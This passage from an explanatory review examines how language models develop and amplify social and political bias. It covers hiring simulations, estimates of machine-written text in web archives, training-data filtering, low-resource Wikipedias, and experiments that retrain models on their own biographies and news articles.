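The experiment is only indirect evidence that readers take up bias from a model's inventions, because its participants saw search results. Other experiments test this more directly by showing people a model's recommendations. One of them, described in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), had 528 participants.

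### A stereotype that starts with chance

The age gap in the résumés matches a stereotype already common online. Models can also form biases about groups they have never encountered. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to act as a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents came from four villages named Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model filled 40 openings one after another, each time choosing among four applicants, one from each village. After each choice, it learned whether the person was a good fit and earned a point if so. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the prompt did not include this information.

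The 20 jobs fell into four categories, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors were high in both, for example, and janitors low in both. To measure segregation, the researchers calculated how widely each village's hires were spread across these categories. If p is the share of a village's hires in a category, the spread is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

and the segregation score is 2 minus the average H of the four villages. A score of 0 means that every village's hires are spread evenly, and 2 means that each village is confined to one category.

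The models averaged 1.39, compared with 0.84 for 200 American participants in an earlier study that used the same task. A village with 85% of its hires in one category and 15% in another would score 1.39, while a split of 70%, 20% and 10% would score about 0.84. Random choices would give 0.25, because ten or so hires per village rarely spread out evenly. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 1.83.

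A simple rule shows how this can happen without any initial prejudice. Suppose a consultant picks a village at random for the first opening in a category and stays with it until a hire fails. Each category has about ten openings, and the first village fills all ten if its first nine hires succeed. The chance of that is 0.9^9, or about 39%. If the first Aima doctor happens to fail, Aimas may never get another chance at such jobs. The consultant will then have no evidence that they would have done just as well.

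To check for existing stereotypes, Wu and colleagues gave the models single openings with no earlier results, 400 for each combination of model and prompt type. The segregation scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. They call these scores well below the random level, but with 400 choices instead of 40, chance alone would produce only about 0.02. A few models may therefore have had slight initial preferences, but far too small to explain the score of 1.39. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) also reports that stereotypes emerged among groups of model agents identified only by numbers. These stereotypes formed within individual runs but were not consistent across runs.

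When Wu and colleagues replaced the villages with real ethnic labels and used jobs that people associate with those groups, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 1.21 and 1.52. The same groups ended up in similar jobs from run to run, which suggests that the models were mostly reproducing existing stereotypes.

In the simulation, unlike in the résumé experiment, the model's earlier choices influence its later ones. This feedback loop occurs within a single conversation, without retraining. But the model learned from results that a program supplied, not from material it invented, so the simulation does not show that fictional biographies would have the same effect.

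### How closely the simulation resembles hiring

One objection is that segregation lost the models no points. With a 90% success rate everywhere, staying with a village that had done well earned as many points on average as trying the others. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 10% success rate, and segregation fell. GPT-4o's segregation score dropped below the random level when it answered without written reasoning, while Llama 4 Maverick's was still 1.23. They then gave each job the success rate that GPT-4o had estimated for the general population, from 6% to 87%. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.82, or 0.60 with written reasoning.

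In another version, each village was best at one category of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%. When asked afterwards which village was best at a job, the models were right 26.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to explore, but 40 openings allow only two or three trials per village and category, which is too few to detect such differences reliably. They also doubled the number of openings, but that would not help much.

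Real applications contain far more than a village name. In a version about placing refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education reduced the segregation score by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. Given the relevant details, most models placed refugees almost at random, but the scores for Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7.

Telling the models to be fair had only a limited effect, but nearly all of them fell below the random level when the prompt offered a bonus for variety. The bonus was a full point for the first hire from a village in a category, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third and so on. If groups really do differ in their training or experience, such a bonus reduces the number of successful hires.

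The immediate feedback is the least realistic part, because an employer may need months to judge a new recruit, and a model that screens résumés may never receive that judgment. The danger is greater when a system keeps records of past hires and uses them for each new opening.

Employers also use many kinds of software besides chatbots. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) reports that about 90% of employers use some AI in hiring. In the study it describes, applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as focus and risk tolerance, and algorithms from the company Pymetrics recommended some of the applicants. The researchers examined more than 4 million applications for nearly 2,000 positions between 2018 and 2022.

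The applications showed little racial disparity overall. But 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for jobs where the tool recommended their group at less than 80% of the rate of the most recommended group. US regulators treat a rate below that threshold as a warning sign of discrimination. Because the tool scored games, invented work histories cannot explain the disparity, and the researchers do not yet know its cause. Hiring companies rarely share such data, so it is hard to find out whether language models that screen résumés produce similar gaps in practice.

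## Machine-written pages in the web archives used for training

Researchers generated the animal stories and the résumés for experiments. Text like this could feed back into training only if it reached the data that developers draw on. Much of that data comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the public web since 2008. Its crawler collects a new snapshot about once a month, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at more than 300 billion pages. The most frequent sites include the blog host Blogspot and Fandom, which hosts fan encyclopedias about films, games and novels, so the archive holds plenty of writing about invented characters. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media.

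Machine-written text made up an estimated 10% to 33% of the English pages in this archive in the summer of 2026. The estimates vary largely because researchers detect such text in different ways and count different pages.

### How detectors work and where they fail

Few websites disclose that a model wrote their text, so all of these estimates depend on detectors. The main one is Open Pangram, a free program from Pangram Labs. Its developers fine-tuned a small language model on examples of human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated text. It scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the researcher chooses the cutoff for counting a page as machine-written. Another detector, Binoculars, needs no labelled examples. It uses a pair of language models to flag text that is unusually predictable.

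Very few people published machine-written text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so pages from before then can be used to measure how often a detector mistakes human writing for a model's. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the detector Open Pangram with a cut-off score of 0.2, and it flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, chose their cut-off differently, and the same program flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Nearly all of these flags were errors, since Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that a site's template can trigger them.

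Missed pages are harder to count, because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be machine-written. On test collections, Open Pangram detected 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts but only 36.3% of those in other languages. Very short texts are difficult for any detector, so Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 words). Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, left out pages whose longest paragraph had fewer than 100 words. Neither count would include a short page such as a clinic's three-line biography of an invented nurse.

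### How much of the web is machine-written

Pew's team drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 in all. In the last snapshot, 10% of pages had significant signs of AI authorship. If the program still wrongly flags about 1% of human pages, roughly a tenth of those flagged pages were written by humans. The team also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial version of the detector. The two programs gave the same result for 96% of them, but about 90% agreement would be expected by chance because both classify most pages as human.

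Many pages in a new snapshot are old, which lowers the overall share of AI-written pages. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% had signs of AI authorship. But Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, so the figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages, which are not a random sample. Software for blogs and news sites often adds a date automatically, while a shop's product page or a plumber's homepage may have none. The people who run those sites may use AI either more or less than bloggers and journalists do.

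Dolezal and colleagues arrived at the same percentage with a different method. They sampled pages that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, took the oldest copy of each, kept those in English and tested the longest paragraph with Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025, about 35% of new sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The match with Pew's figure is partly a coincidence, because Pew's 35% covers everything dated since late 2022, including the months when machine text was still rare, while Dolezal's covers only what was new in mid-2025. The two teams also used detectors from the same company, which may make the same errors.

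The highest and most recent estimate comes from Visokay and colleagues, who scored 5.1 million pages in all languages and then corrected the results for false alarms and misses. They estimate that 24% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. The overall share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

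| Pages | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10% (July) | 32.8% |
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The domain figures in the first column cover English pages, and those in the second cover all languages. Both teams report the highest figures for commercial sites and the lowest for universities and government, but the levels differ by a factor of three or more. Pew's figures for government sites are especially uncertain, since 0.8% of its 669 pages is five pages.

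Some of the gap arises because the teams counted different pages. About 42% of the pages in Common Crawl have too little text for Visokay's analysis, and Pew's team describes no such limit. If detectors flag almost none of those short pages, Pew's 10% becomes about 17% of the longer ones. Allowing for misses and false alarms would raise it to roughly 22%, still well below 32.8%. Visokay's correction combines Open Pangram with Binoculars, but Binoculars performed barely better than chance on real web pages. The English estimate therefore depends on a single detector and on an assumption about how many pages it misses, so the published margin of less than one percentage point either way probably understates the uncertainty.

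Machine text is most common on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. Visokay and colleagues attribute 78.8% of the growth in machine text since 2021 to the two least-linked of their six groups, though these also hold 70.5% of the pages. Search engines may still lead readers to such text. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) reports that models had written most of the text on 4.3% of randomly sampled sites, but on about 10% of the sites Bing returned for WikiHow article titles. The study judged each site by the Binoculars scores of at least 15 pages, which should even out some of the detector's errors.

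### What is known about the content

Dolezal and colleagues also found that machine-written sites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other sites were, though the average similarity was low in both groups (0.070 against 0.053, where 1 means the same meaning). The machine-written sites' average score for positive tone was about twice as high. In monthly data for the web as a whole, similarity and positive tone both rose with the AI share, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.56, but anything else that increased steadily over those three years would also correlate with the AI share.

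The same test found no significant loss of factual accuracy or stylistic diversity, although most American adults in the team's survey believed both were declining. The result doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because with only 33 monthly samples, a correlation had to reach about 0.34 to count as significant. The correlation for similarity of style was 0.24.

More uniform and cheerful pages would fit with the narrowing that other researchers found in models' stories. But Pew's, Dolezal's and Visokay's teams did not measure social bias or estimate how much of the machine-written text is fictional. A flagged page may be a product description, or an article that a person wrote and a chatbot polished. A clinic's biography of a real nurse counts as machine-written if a chatbot tidied it up, even though the nurse's sex is a fact.

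The missing figure matters because the effect of machine text on the pool depends on its share. Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical, that 87% of the nurses on human-written pages are women and 97% of those on machine-written pages. If models wrote a tenth of all pages about nurses, the overall share of women would be 88%. If they wrote a third, it would be about 90%. The shift could be larger for animal stories. In the river stories, people made 13.4% of their animals female and the models 2.8%, so a pool with one third machine stories would have about 9.9%, a drop of a quarter. Nobody knows whether the real share of machine-written animal stories online is close to a third or close to zero.

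### From the crawl to the training set

Developers seldom train on a raw web crawl. They first apply simple rules, such as discarding pages that have fewer than three sentences or contain banned words (*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, 2025). Next they remove duplicates, often with MinHash, which breaks each text into small pieces and estimates what proportion of the pieces two texts share. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues used this method to discard articles that scored above 85%. Many developers also have a model rate the quality of the remaining pages, often by their resemblance to a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Finally, developers weight their sources, for example by repeating books and encyclopedia articles several times during training while using most web pages once.

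None of these steps is aimed at social bias, and they would catch only some kinds of machine text. Deduplication, for example, would remove most of a thousand nurse biographies that followed one template but keep a thousand differently worded stories about Elias and his lighthouse.

Quality ratings could favour machine-written text. In *ReScraper* (2026), a model that checks cleaned web pages is prompted to remove "auto-generated, garbled or incoherent text", keep stories, and judge only the text itself. A fluent machine-written story about an invented nurse would probably pass. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports that documents removed from a Portuguese collection by two standard sets of quality rules were harder for language models to predict than those that remained. Models tend to write predictable text, so such rules may keep a larger share of it than of human writing, though the paper did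 not test this. Filters against repetition have the opposite effect because they remove text that is easy to predict.

Developers mostly choose filters by how well the resulting model does on standard tests. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on pages selected for quality did better on eight such tests than models trained on randomly selected pages. A filter could raise those scores and still leave in mostly stories with male animals. Developers with enough computing power may also filter less in future, because *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filtering seems to stop affecting performance at that scale. However, its experiments used pages from before 2023, which probably contained little machine-written text.

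Outsiders can rarely check how much machine-written text remains in a finished training set. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), developers usually keep the detailed make-up of their training data private, with exceptions such as Dolma, the public collection behind the first OLMo models. European and Californian law now require some disclosure. The three web surveys did not follow pages beyond the archives. The share of machine text in the finished set could be lower than in the crawl if filters remove much of it, or higher, especially since developers also add synthetic data on purpose.

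A skewed training set might have a limited effect on the stories a finished model writes. Dolezal and colleagues expect machine text from the web to affect mainly the first, general stage of training, because later stages mostly use other data. In OLMo 3, those later stages more than tripled the odds of a female character, so they could easily outweigh a small shift in the web text.

### Wikipedias with few human writers

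A thousand invented biographies would make up fewer than one in a million usable pages in an average Common Crawl snapshot. For a language with little text online, the same thousand could be a noticeable share of a model's training text. The Wikipedia edition in such a language is often one of the few public sources, and machines have written much of it.

Tatariya and colleagues cleaned every Wikipedia except the English one using steps that developers normally apply to raw web pages. They removed duplicates, near-duplicates and text in the wrong script, which eliminated 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, because many of the articles were very short. The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles. The Yoruba one lost almost 60% of its 33,819, many of which consisted of the single word for "reference". Most of these articles probably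 came from simple bots that filled in templates, not from language models, and they contained no invented people. But cleaning leaves little text. A thousand biographies of invented nurses would make up about 3% of the articles in the Yoruba Wikipedia before cleaning and 7% after identical articles are removed.

Greenlandic is a more extreme case. In September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. One member explains why in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. The language has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had often produced nonsense that the only active administrator had to find and delete. The committee feared that readers and software might take the nonsense for real Greenlandic, which would harm the language itself.

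Translation can also spread fluent text that nobody has checked. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) notes that editors may translate an AI-generated article into further languages. In March 2026, Holwerda's *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* quoted a report that Wikipedia had restricted paid contributors whose AI translations added errors to articles. Translation software can also introduce social bias when it has to supply a gender that the original leaves out. For example, "the nurse" must become either "la enfermera" or "el enfermero" in Spanish. None of these studies counted how often this happens on Wikipedia.

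The share of machine-written pages varies widely between languages. In a set of Wikipedia articles on matching topics, *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) identified 44 of 106 Swahili articles (42%) as made by bots or Wikipedia's translation tool, compared with 7% or less in most European languages. Excluding such articles barely changed the paper's measure of how differently the language editions treat religion, so machine-made articles do not always affect overall results.

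Some small Wikipedias are of good quality. Tatariya and colleagues placed 113 editions in the least-resourced languages in the cleanest of their four groups, which they take as a sign of dedicated moderators. For the other editions, models trained on the cleaned text mostly did as well as models trained on all of it, or better. But the filters remove copies and text in foreign scripts, so they would leave a fluent, original and stereotyped biography in place.

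## Biographies and news articles fed back into the model that wrote them

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether a model learns stereotypes from generated biographies by training a small model on biographies that it had written itself. After five rounds, the model recognised nurses far more reliably when they were female and attorneys far more reliably when they were male. Both gaps had been much smaller before the first round.

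### How the model wrote its own training text

The researchers started with Bias in Bios, a collection of human-written biographies labeled by gender and occupation. They took about 990 biographies for each of 28 occupations (27,752 in all) so that the model would not drift toward the most common occupations. They did not balance the genders within each occupation. In the test set, women make up about 91% of the nurses and men about 85% of the surgeons.

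The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba with about half a billion weights. The researchers first trained it on the human biographies and then had it write the same number of new ones, in one of two ways. In *seeded generation*, the model received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest. The average biography has only 78 tokens, so a large part of the resulting text was still human. In *few-shot generation*, the model received three human biographies of people in the same occupation and wrote an entire new one.

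One seed describes a woman who studied nutrition in Utah and trained as a dietitian. The human-written original goes on to mention Italian cooking, Pilates classes and her four children. The model's versions instead list hospitals, degrees and clinical interests, and the second round's version calls her Dr. Poythewalley. The fourth round's version ends with "Continue reading" twice, like text from a web page.

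This seed begins with "She", which fixes the dietitian's gender before the model writes anything. The experiment therefore shows little about whether the model would invent more female nurses over time. Proskurina and colleagues measured whether the model's reading of real biographies changed, and they do not report the share of women among the invented nurses.

They also compared two ways of training. In *recursive training*, they train the latest model further on its newest biographies each round, so changes build up in its weights as well as in the text. In *restarted training*, which they call iterative, they use the latest model only to write the biographies, then train the same earlier model on them each round, so changes can carry over only through the text.

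### The equal-opportunity gap

For the test, the researchers showed the model a human biography that it had not seen in training and asked which of two occupations fitted it. The wrong option was always the same for a given occupation: physician for nurses, for example, and paralegal for attorneys. The *equal-opportunity gap* for an occupation is

g = (share of men recognised correctly) − (share of women recognised correctly).

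A gap of zero means that the model is equally likely to recognise men and women who do the job. For nurses, the gap widened from −8.75 percentage points after training on human biographies to −42.75 after five rounds of recursive training on seeded biographies. The paper gives only these differences, but if the model recognised 95% of female nurses both times, it would have recognised about 86% of male nurses at the start and 52% at the end. It would have classified the remaining 48% of male nurses as physicians.

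To summarise all 28 occupations, Proskurina and colleagues squared the gaps, averaged the squares and took the square root:

G = √[(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₂₈²) / 28].

Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling out, and it gives large gaps extra weight. In this run, the paper's main example, G rose from 13.18 points to a peak of 20.37 in the fourth round, then ended at 19.38.

Nurses and attorneys account for about two thirds of the increase in the squared gaps. The gap for attorneys grew from 20.5 to 48.95 points in favour of men. Without these two occupations, G would have risen only from about 13.0 to 15.6. The gap widened in 20 of the 28 occupations, but in most of them the increase was modest.

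Proskurina and colleagues conclude that the loop reinforces associations already present in the human biographies. The results for nurses, attorneys and professors fit this, but others don't. The gap for filmmakers grew from 2.6 to 28.7 points in favour of women, which is hard to explain as a stereotype about film-making. The paper lists interior designers as an example of amplification, but their gap rose from 30.1 points to 49.3 in the fourth round and then fell to 20.7 by the end, below where it started. In the last three rounds, the gap for physicians, whom the model had to tell apart from nurses, went from 5.1 points to 43.7 and back down to 11.8.

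### Four runs and a control

Such swings make the results for single occupations unreliable, especially because the paper reports only one run for each combination of writing and training. The nurse gap, for example, ended up four times as large in the main run as in either of the restarted runs. The table also includes a control run in which the researchers kept training the model on the original human biographies. Every run starts from the same model, with a G of 13.18 and a nurse gap of −8.75.

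| Training text and method | G after first round | Highest G | Final G | Final nurse gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, recursive | 15.84 | 20.37 | 19.38 | −42.75 |
| Few-shot, recursive | 16.36 | 18.82 | 13.45 | −28.72 |
| Seeded, restarted | 17.51 | 18.34 | 17.92 | −11.71 |
| Few-shot, restarted | 16.39 | 19.66 | 18.90 | −10.39 |
| Human biographies only (four rounds) | 12.57 | 12.57 | 12.57 | not reported |

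The most important evidence in the paper is the control, which appears only in the last table of the appendix. It shows that repeated training alone doesn't explain the wider gap. The first training on human biographies raised G from 10.32 to 13.18, but in four more rounds on the same biographies, G stayed between 11.3 and 12.6. In the four runs with machine-written text, G was above 13.18 after each of the 20 rounds. Something in the model's own writing probably explains the increase.

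It is less clear how far the increase compounds. In every run, G rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points in the first round, and later changes were uneven. The seeded restarted run ended less than half a point above its first-round value, so most of its increase came from learning from machine-written text once. G rose more in the later rounds of the main run, but it is hard to separate growth from chance with a single run.

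The two seeded runs suggest that chance matters a good deal. In one passage, Proskurina and colleagues write that restarted training begins from the model trained on human biographies. If so, the first round followed the same procedure in both runs, yet the nurse gap was −7.01 in one and −27.18 in the other. In another passage, they write that restarted training begins from the original Qwen model, in which case the runs differed from the outset.

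### Whether bias grows before quality falls

The paper's title refers to a "fairness collapse" that comes before ordinary model collapse. According to Proskurina and colleagues, bias can increase before the usual quality measures show a problem. Their main evidence is that perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the main run while the gap widened.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i, then for a text of N tokens

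perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N].

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in sixteen would have a perplexity of 16, and lower perplexity means better prediction. The fall from 16.07 to 10.55 means the typical probability of the right token rose from about 6% to 9.5%.

However, the falling perplexity does not show that the model remained as good as it had been, because the researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training data. This data was written by humans at the start, but by the fifth round, the previous round's model had written half of it. Models tend to write predictable text, so the test may only have become easier. Perplexity also fell in the control, from 16.07 to 12.01, because the model kept seeing the same biographies.

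A better check is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%. In the main run, the model's score fell from 42.14% to 32.08%, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing. A loss of this size is a clear warning sign, although Proskurina and colleagues call the drop gradual and the model's general performance "comparatively stable".

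After four further rounds, the control model, trained only on human biographies, scored 34.57% on MMLU, and the model in the main run scored 33.82%. Both had lost nearly the same amount of knowledge, probably because they had trained for so long on a small set of biographies. But G was 12.57 in the control and 20.37 in the main run, so the wider gap is not simply a side effect of the lost knowledge.

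The restarted runs support the same conclusion. Their MMLU scores fell by only 3.0 and 4.8 points, but their final gaps were about as large as the main run's. The claim about timing also has some support. In the first round, G rose in all four runs, while MMLU fell by at most 1.6 points and did not fall at all in the seeded restarted run. In the main run, however, the gap then barely moved for two rounds, and its largest jump came after MMLU had dropped to 35.54%. Bias rose first, but most of the increase did not come before the decline in quality.

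The gap cannot serve as a warning sign by itself, because it can shrink as a model gets worse. In the few-shot recursive run, G peaked at 18.82 in the second round and then fell to 13.45, almost back to where it started, which could have been mistaken for recovery. By then the model scored 24.63% on MMLU, no better than guessing, and it picked the right occupation for only 71.7% of the biographies, down from 80%. The gap for attorneys dropped from 43.8 points to 0.2 over the last three rounds. A model that gives the same answer for every biography has no gap, because it does equally badly for men and women.

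### Other measures of bias

Proskurina and colleagues also used two general tests of stereotypes. One of them, CrowS-Pairs, contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so a model with no preference would score 50%. In the main run, the score on the gender questions rose from 57.81% to 61.25%, then fell to 55.63%, the same as the original model's score before any training. The four runs ended between 55.6% and 61.6%, with no consistent trend.

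The other test, SoFA, measures how much the probability of a stereotyped statement changes when the group it mentions changes. Its score doubled in the main run, from 0.509 to 1.020, and ended higher than it began in the other three. The increase is consistent with growing bias, but the human-only control includes neither SoFA nor CrowS-Pairs, so it cannot rule out other explanations. A model trained for several rounds on short biographies may give more erratic probabilities to all other kinds of sentences, which could raise a score of this type.

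The control is conclusive for one other measure, the difference in how well the model predicts men's and women's biographies. This difference grew from 0.093 to 0.106 in the main run, which the paper counts as evidence of amplification, but it also grew to 0.103 in the control, where the model saw no machine-written text. The evidence for fairness collapse therefore comes mostly from the equal-opportunity gap.

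### GPT-2 and the slant of the news

The idea that bias and model collapse are separate problems comes from an earlier experiment on political slant. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) retrained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on its own news articles for ten rounds, and the articles soon contained invented events. Political slant differs from social bias, which concerns how text treats groups of people, but the retraining loop works in the same way.

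The researchers began with 1,518 articles that American news outlets had published between 2012 and 2018. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, as rated by the organisation AllSides, each supplied a third. After training on these articles, GPT-2 rewrote each one. It received the headline and then successive blocks of 64 tokens from the original, and wrote 64 new tokens after each. The new articles became the only training data for the next round.

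To measure slant, the team trained a separate program on other articles from the same collection, after removing the names of outlets and authors. The program scored 0.92 out of 1 on unseen human-written articles, by a measure that penalizes both missed articles and false alarms.

GPT-2 leaned right before any of this training, producing 46.8% right-leaning articles, 47.9% centrist ones and only about 5% left-leaning ones. The right-leaning share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles, which should have corrected the lean. In the loop, it rose further to 67.6% by the sixth round, then levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so right-leaning articles mainly replaced left-leaning ones. The loop contributed about 14 of the 34 points by which 67.6% exceeds an even third, and the other 20 were present before GPT-2 had learned from any of its own articles.

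An NBC article about Donald Trump's immigration policy illustrates the change. The original explained why, for electoral reasons, Trump could not soften his position. The first machine version replaced "undocumented immigrants" with "illegal immigrants". By the fourth round, the text praised the president as "a man of action" and wrongly said Barack Obama had signed the order that suspended travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. The slant program gave this version a 99.5% probability of being right-leaning.

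The tenth version consists largely of the words "the president" repeated, yet the program still gave it a 58% chance of being right-leaning. The program was trained to classify articles written by people, so its score for gibberish means little. The rise up to the sixth round is more believable than anything after it, but the text was already getting worse by then.

Wang and colleagues found that perplexity fell over the rounds despite this decline, as if the model were improving, because repeated words are easy to predict. In one article about the Islamic State, perplexity fell from 6.68 in the first version to 4.23 in the tenth round, while the readability score, on a scale from 0 (noise) to 3 (clean), fell from 2.58 to 1.24. The falling perplexity in the biography experiment could hide a similar loss of readability.

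The method used to select GPT-2's words may partly explain both the growing slant and the collapse. Wang and colleagues generated text deterministically so that others could repeat the experiment. This method always gives the same output for the same prompt, and it can exaggerate a skew, as in Taori and Hashimoto's example of nurses and doctors. Proskurina's team instead sampled at a temperature of 0.9 after comparing four settings. Lower temperatures had produced biographies with a poorer vocabulary that stayed too close to their seeds.

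### Whether slant and collapse involve different neurons

Wang and colleagues also examined 9,216 neurons in 66 versions of GPT-2 from six training chains. A neuron in a language model combines many incoming numbers into one output. For each neuron, they tested whether changes in its weights from one version to the next correlated with changes in the share of slanted articles, and separately with changes in text quality.

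The weights of 3,243 neurons were significantly related to slant and those of 1,033 to quality, but only 389 neurons were in both groups. Wang and colleagues infer that slant and collapse have largely different causes inside the model.

Slant was related to 35% of all the neurons, so two unrelated lists of these sizes would share about 364 neurons. The actual overlap was 389, slightly more than that. This fits the idea that slant and quality changed independently, but it doesn't show that the model keeps them in separate places. The test's 5% threshold would also let through about 460 neurons by chance alone, nearly half as many as are on the quality list.

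A second analysis measured the neurons' activity instead of their weights. It linked 3,062 neurons to slant and only two to quality. Wang and colleagues consider this particularly strong evidence, but the count of two is suspicious because chance alone should link hundreds of neurons to quality. Neurons in one model tend to change together, so the number that pass a test can vary widely. The researchers also did not switch any neurons off to see whether slant or quality changed, so all these results are correlations.

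The theoretical argument that bias growth and model collapse have separate causes is easier to defend. In the paper's published 2025 version, Wang and colleagues report simulations in which bias grows even without the sampling error that starts model collapse. If a training method systematically favours one kind of text, a larger sample will not remove the preference.

### What slowed the slant

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to train GPT-2 for five times as long in each round, so that it almost memorised its training articles. The idea came from Taori and Hashimoto, who had found that a model overfitted in this way tends to reproduce the proportions in its data, and that this slowed the growth of toxic language and repetition. Overfitting GPT-2 limited the slant in the early rounds but not the later ones, and it made the text even worse.

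The other two remedies included human articles in the training data. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real articles in each round, the right-leaning share was 41.9% after ten rounds. When they added each new set of machine-written articles to all the earlier data instead of replacing it, the share was 42.7%. Both figures are below GPT-2's original 46.8%, so the balanced human articles moved the model partway back toward balance. The text remained readable in both cases.

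The human articles could do this only because they were balanced. In another experiment, the researchers started with 1,518 articles from centrist outlets alone. Keeping 10% of these in every round again prevented collapse, but the share of centrist output still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues treat this as proof that bias can grow without collapse. The bias did grow from round to round, but it did not exceed the human baseline, because all of the training articles were centrist and the model's output was still moving toward them. The result does show that human text cannot correct a slant it shares with the model.

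The same limit applies to biographies. In the seeded runs, human writing made up nearly half of every training text in every round, and the gap still widened. The human half was always the opening, and the model wrote the rest of the biography. To counter the bias, a developer would probably have to choose human text that offsets it, for example by adding biographies of male nurses. Wang and colleagues suggest weighting the data in this way, but warn that it could bring back sampling error and with it the risk of collapse.

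### From small models to larger ones

GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B are tiny by current standards, and researchers chose them because they had to train dozens of versions. A later experiment found a similar pattern in a larger model. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeated the news test on models including Llama 3.1 8B, which has 16 times as many weights as the Qwen model. This separate team used the same collection of news articles as the GPT-2 study.

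Their loop also imitates users who leave when a system serves them badly. The starting data contained 3,000 left-leaning articles and 2,000 right-leaning ones, and the left-leaning share shrank with each round. This alone could push a model to the right, so the researchers ran a control in which the share shrank the same way but all the articles were written by humans. On a balanced test, Llama's right-leaning share rose from 55.9% to 71.4% after three rounds of training on its own text, compared with 59.8% in the control, so about 12 percentage points of the final slant came from using machine-written text.

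Llama lost much less knowledge than the small Qwen model did. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.2% to 56.5%, while the control's stayed at about 58%. Text quality fell from 2.54 to 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 3, mostly in the first round, when the slant also increased most. The experiment is therefore good evidence that slant can grow while general knowledge stays nearly intact, but not that slant grows before text quality declines.

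On this test, a larger model did not resist the effects of the loop, although it might have been expected to. Wang, Cai and colleagues reduced the slant by having the model write several continuations for each article and keeping those that were readable and matched the article's own leaning. They also found that differences in accuracy between groups shrank during the loop, the opposite of what happened to the nurses and attorneys. The two results do not conflict directly, because the groups in this case were easy and hard mathematics questions.

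Bias does not always grow, even in small models. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained models with one to two billion weights on tweets by US senators. In each round, they trained a fresh base model on a growing pool of human and machine-written tweets. They varied the share of left-wing tweets in the human data from none to all, and repeated every chain of rounds five times with different random choices.

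Neutral tweets gradually replaced the most extreme ones. When the human tweets came entirely from one side, the models' tweets became less partisan over the rounds. A moderate lean to the left grew stronger, while a moderate lean to the right became a lean to the left. One possible explanation is that the models already had a slight lean and the loop drew the tweets toward it, as it may have drawn GPT-2's articles to the right. If so, neither the direction of bias in the human text nor a result from a single model is a good guide to where a loop will end.

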